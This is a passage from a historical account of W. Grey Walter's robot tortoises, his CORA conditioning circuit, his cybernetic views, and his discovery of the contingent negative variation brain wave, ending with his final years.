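The surviving photograph does not show the dance as Walter described it. His published drawing has a complex, irregular track, whereas in the photograph Elsie moves towards and away from the mirror in a regular pattern. The candle on Elsie's back was much brighter than the headlamp and stayed lit. Holland thinks Elsie was probably approaching the candle's reflection, bumping into the mirror and backing off. The dance may well have happened on other occasions.

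The same problem affects the photograph of Elmer and Elsie together. The caption describes a "stately" dance in which each tortoise responds to the other's headlamp, followed by a "ruthless competition" to enter the lit hutch. Another photograph shows that a candle's reflection was bright enough to attract a tortoise, so the candles probably caused at least some of the interaction.

#### Recharging

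Walter designed the tortoises to recharge themselves in a hutch containing a 20-watt lamp and a battery charger. The lamp would repel a tortoise with a full battery. As the battery ran down, the valves amplified less, so the lamp would stop repelling the tortoise and it would enter the hutch. The charger would hold it there until the battery was full, and then the lamp would drive it out again.

Holland found no record of a tortoise completing this cycle. Two photographs show Elsie entering the hutch, but their captions describe only "simple goal-seeking". Walter admitted that most of the tortoises, if left alone, would run out of power before reaching it. The lamp eventually set fire to the hutch, and nobody fitted a charger to the replacement. Even so, Time's *Science* column reported that bright light led the tortoises to their "food", and Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern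 Robotics* still presented recharging as an ordinary part of their behaviour in 2026.

Replicas give some support to the rest of the design. According to the University of Bristol, Holland's team built two in 1995 with Warren's help, using original parts where they could, including transparent shells that Warren had been using to cover plants in his garden. The replicas have modern motors because the original motors needed constant skilled attention, so they are better evidence of what the circuit could do than of how often Elmer and Elsie did it.

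### CORA

The tortoises could not learn. Walter designed CORA, the Conditioned Reflex Analogue, to imitate how Pavlov's dogs learned. If a whistle repeatedly came just before a flash of light, the circuit built up a record of these pairings. When the record passed a threshold, it started an oscillation that acted as a memory. While the oscillation lasted, the whistle alone could produce the response to light. Without further pairings, the oscillation slowly died away.

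People disagree about whether Walter ever put this circuit inside a moving tortoise. Boden writes that CORA was a box on a workbench, and that Walter connected it to a tortoise's circuitry but never built it into a tortoise. The surviving box is in the Science Museum, and the Science Museum Group's *Conditioned Reflex Analogue, 'CORA', England, 1950-1953* says Warren built it in about 1953.

But Walter had described a learning robot earlier. His *A Machine that Learns* (1951), in *Scientific American*, presented *Machina docilis* as a descendant of the tortoise. Chapman Pincher, a newspaper science reporter, wrote in January 1951 that he had seen a tortoise-like "Cora" in Paris that responded to a whistle after twenty lessons. Walter also said he had taught a moving model to avoid a stool by blowing a police whistle and kicking the model about a dozen times. When he removed the stool and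 blew the whistle, the model still swerved. He probably fitted a learning circuit to a tortoise for a while and later reused the name Cora for the demonstration box. But no such tortoise survives, and most of the evidence comes from Walter.

Walter then tried to teach the model that one note of the whistle meant food and another meant an obstacle. When he sounded both, it went into a dark part of the room and circled there for about five minutes. He compared this to a neurosis and listed three cures: rest, shock (switching the circuits off and on again) and surgery (cutting out the learning circuit). He preferred surgery. Psychiatric patients at his own institute were also treated with rest, shock and surgery, but the comparison proves nothing about those treatments, because Walter knew exactly which part of the machine was causing the trouble.

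### Walter's views on machines

Walter gave his fullest defence of model-building in *The Development and Significance of Cybernetics*, his 1963 essay for *Anarchy*. He called models "crystallized hypotheses" and said they should be pure, transparent and brittle. Every part of a pure model has a definite job, and a transparent model is simple enough for a scientist to see the problem through it. A brittle model stops working if it is bad, so people can't rescue it the way they can rescue a verbal theory, by changing what its words mean.

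Walter argued that anyone who thought free will was more than a tortoise's choice between two lights should define the difference, and he said the same about self-recognition. This challenge is useful because it forces critics to be precise. But if a machine satisfies a definition, that may only show that the definition is poor. Walter partly accepted this, since he offered the tortoises as a reason to look for better definitions.

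In the essay, Walter also warned against hype. A sketch of a possible machine could easily grow into a rumour of a real super-robot, and he saw a danger of myth-makers "reporting dragons where there are only electronic tortoises". He admitted that early claims for cybernetics had been over-dramatised. He had made some of them himself, including in the 1948 BBC talk about a mechanical pet that he had not started to build.

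In his *Anarchy* essay, Walter worried about what people might do and did not warn of any danger from machines themselves. He thought hidden messages in advertising and propaganda could be "sinister", and he expected a struggle over the use of cybernetics in society: "who is to control whom and with what purpose?" Pincher had reported from Paris in 1951 that some experts feared they had created something more dangerous than the atom bomb, but he did not attribute that fear to Walter.

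He answered in political terms, describing elections as a way of amplifying opinion and saying that a dictator who arrests critics destroys his own source of information. New ideas start with minorities, he argued, so any stable government has to listen to them. He wrote that the brain has no boss and that, if it resembles any political system, it is an "anarcho-syndicalist community". This view suited the magazine and his own politics, but how nerve cells are organised does not determine how people should govern themselves.

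### From toys to behaviour-based robots

Scientists commonly dismissed the tortoises as toys, for nearly thirty years according to Boden. The publicity put off even some members of the Ratio Club. One newspaper said in 1949 that the machines could climb stairs, dance a jig and recharge themselves from the light in a room. Walter encouraged this sort of coverage and was quoted describing his "hobby of making toys with brains". He also never published a full scientific account. Holland thinks it would have been practically impossible to work out from the published descriptions alone how the tortoises produced each behaviour.

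Opinion of the tortoises changed after the rise of behaviour-based robotics in the late 1980s. Instead of a central system that planned every movement, engineers such as Rodney Brooks gave robots a set of simple behaviours, some of which could override others. Each behaviour connected sensors fairly directly to motors. Walter's notes from around 1960 describe a tortoise in much the same way. They list four patterns (exploring, approaching light, avoiding bright light and avoiding obstacles), with obstacle avoidance taking priority over both responses to light. Boden considers this equivalent to Brooks's "subsumption architecture", and Holland calls the tortoises the first behaviour-based robots.

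The resemblance is better evidence that Walter anticipated the idea than that he influenced it. He wrote the notes about a decade after building Elmer and Elsie and did not publish them in his lifetime. Light-following machines also predated the tortoises. Boden mentions Philidog, a French robot dog of 1929 that followed a torch and barked when the light came too close to its nose. Walter's contribution was to use such a machine to study how a nervous system might work.

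Boden's one reservation about calling Walter the pioneer of "real artificial life" is that she thinks Ashby has an equal claim. Ashby finished his Homeostat in 1948, before Walter had shown anyone a tortoise. It had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet on top. If a magnet swung too far, switches changed the machine's internal settings more or less at random until all four magnets were steady again. The Homeostat could not move around a room and was much less fun to watch, but unlike Elmer and Elsie, it could reorganise itself after a disturbance.

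## The contingent negative variation and the end of Walter's research

Walter continued the conditioning work he had started at Cambridge, and Cooper writes that in the early 1960s it led to the discovery of a brain wave called the contingent negative variation, or CNV. The set-up resembled CORA's whistle and flash, with a person in place of the circuit. Walter, Cooper, Aldridge (the former Vivian Dovey), McCallum and Winter published the results in *Nature* in 1964. The paper's title called the wave "an electric sign of sensorimotor association and expectancy".

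### The 1964 experiment

The subject heard a click. One second later a light began to flicker, and the subject pressed a button to stop it. According to *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action*, a later EEG study of decisions, the same wave appeared when the flicker came first and the clicks second.

A click or a burst of flashes on its own produced only a brief response in the EEG, and pairing them changed little. But when the researchers asked the subject to press the button, a slow negative shift appeared after the click and lasted until the flashes and the press. Jerome Cohen, who worked with Walter on the CNV, puts its size at about 20 microvolts (millionths of a volt) at the top of the head in *Very Slow Brain Potentials Relating to Expectancy*. He used the same basic procedure with more than 100 adults and found the CNV in practically all who cooperated.

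A wave of that size is hard to see among alpha waves and other background activity, so the researchers average several trials. They line up the trials at the click and take the mean voltage at each instant. The CNV remains in the average because it is negative every time, while the background partly cancels out because it is positive in some trials and negative in others. If the background is unrelated to the click, its typical size in the average falls with the square root of the number of trials. For example, a background of 35 microvolts in a single trial would fall to about 10 after twelve trials (35 ÷ √12), while the CNV would still be 20. Cohen says that ten to twelve trials were usually enough.

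According to Shipton's obituary, *W. Grey Walter*, Walter was a great builder of instruments but, ironically, discovered the CNV just by looking at a routine record. This is believable because some people have CNVs large enough to see in a single trial, and Cohen printed an example. Comparing conditions by eye is harder.

The comparisons were the most important part of the 1964 paper. The table combines two later accounts of them, by Mento (2013), in *The passive CNV*, and Bausenhart and Ulrich (2026), in *What is prepared in temporal preparation?*

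| Condition | CNV |
|---|---|
| Click and flashes, with nothing to do | None |
| Click and flashes, with a button press | Clear |
| Flashes missing from some trials | Smaller |
| Flashes missing from every trial | Faded after about 30 trials |
| Researchers said no more responses were needed | None |
| Subject decided each time whether to press | Only when the subject pressed |
| No flashes, but the subject kept track of when they were due | Clear |

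Pavlov would have expected the slow fading, since his dogs also stopped salivating if the food stopped coming. But a few words from the researchers could also abolish the wave, so it depended on what people understood about the task as well as on past pairings. CORA could imitate the fading but not the effect of the researchers' words.

Walter's group inferred that the CNV followed the subject's own estimate of how likely the flashes were at that moment. The trials with missing flashes support this. The trials in which subjects made their own decisions fit less well, because there was no wave when the subject chose not to press, even though the flashes were just as likely. Mento writes that this result led the group to suggest that intention also mattered.

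The two accounts also disagree about the condition in which subjects kept track of the time. Bausenhart and Ulrich write that the subjects responded when the flashes were due, whereas Mento writes that they judged the interval without responding. The result is much better evidence for expectancy if Mento is right, because subjects who responded could have been preparing a movement.

### Were the eyes responsible?

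Averaging removes only activity unrelated to the click. If people tend to move their eyes as they wait for the flashes, the effect of that movement remains in the average too. The eyeball carries a steady electric charge, so turning it changes the voltage on the scalp, and a slow drift of the eyes can look much like a CNV.

In 1966 Low and colleagues argued that eye movements did not explain the wave. One of their subjects had glass eyes, which lack the electrical charge of natural eyes, and still produced a CNV. Walter's group had already recorded the wave from electrodes inside the skull. Low later found a similar wave in a monkey paralysed with a drug and in another whose eyes had been removed, but he left open whether it was the same as the human CNV.

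Cohen called the evidence conclusive. One of his own arguments was that the CNV was small at the very front of the head, close to the eyes, where he measured about 12 microvolts, compared with 21 at the top. This argument is weaker than the others because Low's group measured about 23 microvolts at the front.

Low was more cautious in the discussion printed with Cohen's chapter. He cited Hillyard's finding that eye movements contributed 23 per cent of the shift at the top of the head even when people had their eyes closed, and that this contribution varied as much as the brain's. So the eyes do not cause the CNV, but they could easily cause a difference of a few microvolts between two conditions or two groups of patients. To correct for eye movements, Walter connected an electrode above the eye to the reference electrode behind the ear through an adjustable resistor, which the operator turned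 until blinks cancelled out. Low preferred to have people stare at a target.

### Expectancy or preparation to move

Walter at first thought the CNV prepared the brain for action. He suggested that nerve-cell branches near the surface of the cortex became partly depolarised, which brought the cells closer to firing and "primed" the cortex to respond. By 1965 he held the broader view that the wave reflected expectancy, whether or not the person was about to move.

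Cohen agreed, and several results supported him. He and Walter found a CNV in people waiting for a picture that required no response. Cohen also asked a trained subject to think "Now" instead of pressing the button. The wave hardly changed, and a recording of muscle activity showed no hand movement. But someone who has pressed a button many times may prepare the movement even when only thinking about it.

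Another test happened by accident when the button's plug came loose, so that pressing the button no longer stopped the sound that served as the second signal. The subject went on pressing, but the CNV stayed very small. This is hard to explain if the wave is only preparation to move. However, the researchers had also lengthened the interval between the signals, and long intervals can reduce the CNV on their own.

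In 1967 Walter's group recorded by radio from four people during activities that included walking, talking and riding a bicycle, and found the same CNVs as in the laboratory. In another experiment, the equipment switched off the flashes when the subject's negative shift passed a set threshold, so the subject could stop them without touching anything.

Rohrbaugh, Syndulko and Lindsley (1976), in *Brain Wave Components of the Contingent Negative Variation in Humans*, put four seconds between the signals instead of one and found two waves. The early wave followed the warning and was largest over the frontal cortex. The later wave came just before the second signal and was largest over the motor cortex, which controls movement. When the signals are one second apart, the two waves overlap and look like one.

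In 1980 Rohrbaugh and colleagues reproduced the shape of the CNV from separate parts, one related to the stimulus and the other to movement. If a response to a signal and preparation for a movement could add up to the same curve, the link between the two signals might not be needed to explain it. This was the most serious challenge to Walter's interpretation. The shape of the wave could no longer count as evidence of expectancy, although the result did not prove that the brain produces the CNV in this way, since different processes can add up to similar curves.

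Mento and his colleagues tried to isolate expectancy by removing the task. People received repeated pairs of signals, with no instructions and nothing to do. The gap between the signals was 1.5 seconds in 70 per cent of trials and 2.5 or 3 seconds in the rest. A slow negative wave developed during the gap and peaked when the second signal usually came. It grew steeper from one block of trials to the next as people learned the timing. Walter had found no CNV when people had nothing to do, so he was probably more right about expectancy than his own experiment could show.

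Bausenhart and Ulrich take a middle position in their review. They link the early wave to noticing the warning and the late wave mainly to preparing a response. In one experiment they describe, people who had been discouraged from preparing to move did not produce the late wave, even when the second signal was likely to come. But they also cite evidence that brain areas outside the motor system contribute to the CNV, which they think may partly reflect prediction.

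Walter's idea of priming has had mixed support. Larger late CNVs go with faster responses. In Cohen's laboratory, average reaction time fell from 360 to 190 milliseconds when a flash warned people that a tone was coming, though practice may account for some of the improvement. But the pathway from the cortex to the muscles becomes less excitable during the wait. Researchers have tested this by using magnetic pulses over the motor cortex to make a muscle twitch. In one experiment with a half-second wait, the twitches shrank until about 167 milliseconds before the signal to respond. Bausenhart and Ulrich suggest that the brain may be holding back a premature response while other preparation goes on. This would be more complicated than Walter's idea that the cortex simply becomes readier to act.

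### The readiness potential

Popular accounts sometimes confuse the CNV with the readiness potential, another slow negative wave, which Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered in 1964. They asked people to bend a finger abruptly at times of their own choosing, 15 to 25 seconds apart. There was no click to align the trials with, so they used the start of each movement. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* puts the start of the wave at about 1.5 seconds before the finger moved. In *Readiness for Movement*, Kornhuber and Deecke (1989) describe the wave as a sign that the brain is planning, preparing and starting a voluntary act.

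Benjamin Libet used the readiness potential, not the CNV, in his famous experiments on free will. *Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness* recounts his claim that this potential began several hundred milliseconds before people were aware of deciding to move. Walter's standard experiment could not have raised the question of free will in the same way, because the flashes signalled when to press.

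The readiness potential and the CNV can occur together. Walter called the readiness potential the "intention wave", and when he let people start the signals themselves by pressing a button, it came before the press and then merged into the CNV. Cohen thought the readiness potential might be a special case of the CNV in which both signals are internal. On this view, the person first realises that it is time to move and then decides to go. The idea is attractive but hard to test, because an experimenter cannot control when either event happens.

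*Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action* cites evidence that the readiness potential and the late CNV come from different parts of the brain. *EEG-based action anticipation in human-robot interaction* notes that researchers still debate whether the late parts of the two waves are the same phenomenon.

### Medical uses

Hospitals were using Walter's slow waves within a few years, but they have found no use for the CNV. Cohen was already looking for differences in psychiatric and neurological patients, and Low replied that a reliable clinical test would probably have to wait until someone knew what the wave was contingent on.

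Migraine is one of the more promising areas. Giesen, Rimmele and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between Contingent Negative Variation and afterimage duration in migraine patients*, report that patients tend to have a larger early CNV than healthy people, especially on the day before an attack. Regular recordings could therefore help predict attacks, but so far only researchers have used them for this, because the measurements are complex and slow. In their own study, Giesen and colleagues could use the results from only 29 of the 67 patients they examined, mostly because a migraine came too close to the test day or because of equipment problems.

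### The accident and Walter's last years

Walter had ridden motor scooters since the late 1940s, at first to save money on transport. In June 1970 his scooter hit a horse, and he was unconscious for about three weeks from 13 June. He described the accident and his survival in "My Miracle", an article published in the journal *Theoria to Theory* in 1972. Barrett dates the injury to 1969, but Walter wrote that he was 60 at the time, and he did not turn 60 until February 1970.

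Cooper writes that the accident caused severe brain damage and effectively ended Walter's career. Shipton is more cheerful in the obituary *W. Grey Walter*, writing that Walter "continued to travel, teach and entertain". Both accounts can be true, since Walter had always talked well and might still have given good lectures when he could no longer run a research programme. His family life was also difficult. Timothy, his son with Vivian Dovey, had muscular dystrophy and was about to start his third year at Cambridge when the accident happened. Timothy died in 1976, aged about 27.

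In 1974 the Royal College of Physicians awarded Walter its Oliver-Sharpey prize. The following year the EEG Society created a Grey Walter medal for outstanding services to clinical neurophysiology and made him its first recipient.

Walter died of a heart attack in Bristol in May 1977, aged 67. Shipton gives the date as 3 May and Cooper as 6 May. Cooper's date is probably right, because he also gives the address of the Clifton flat where Walter died and the date of the cremation, 12 May, which suggests he checked the records.
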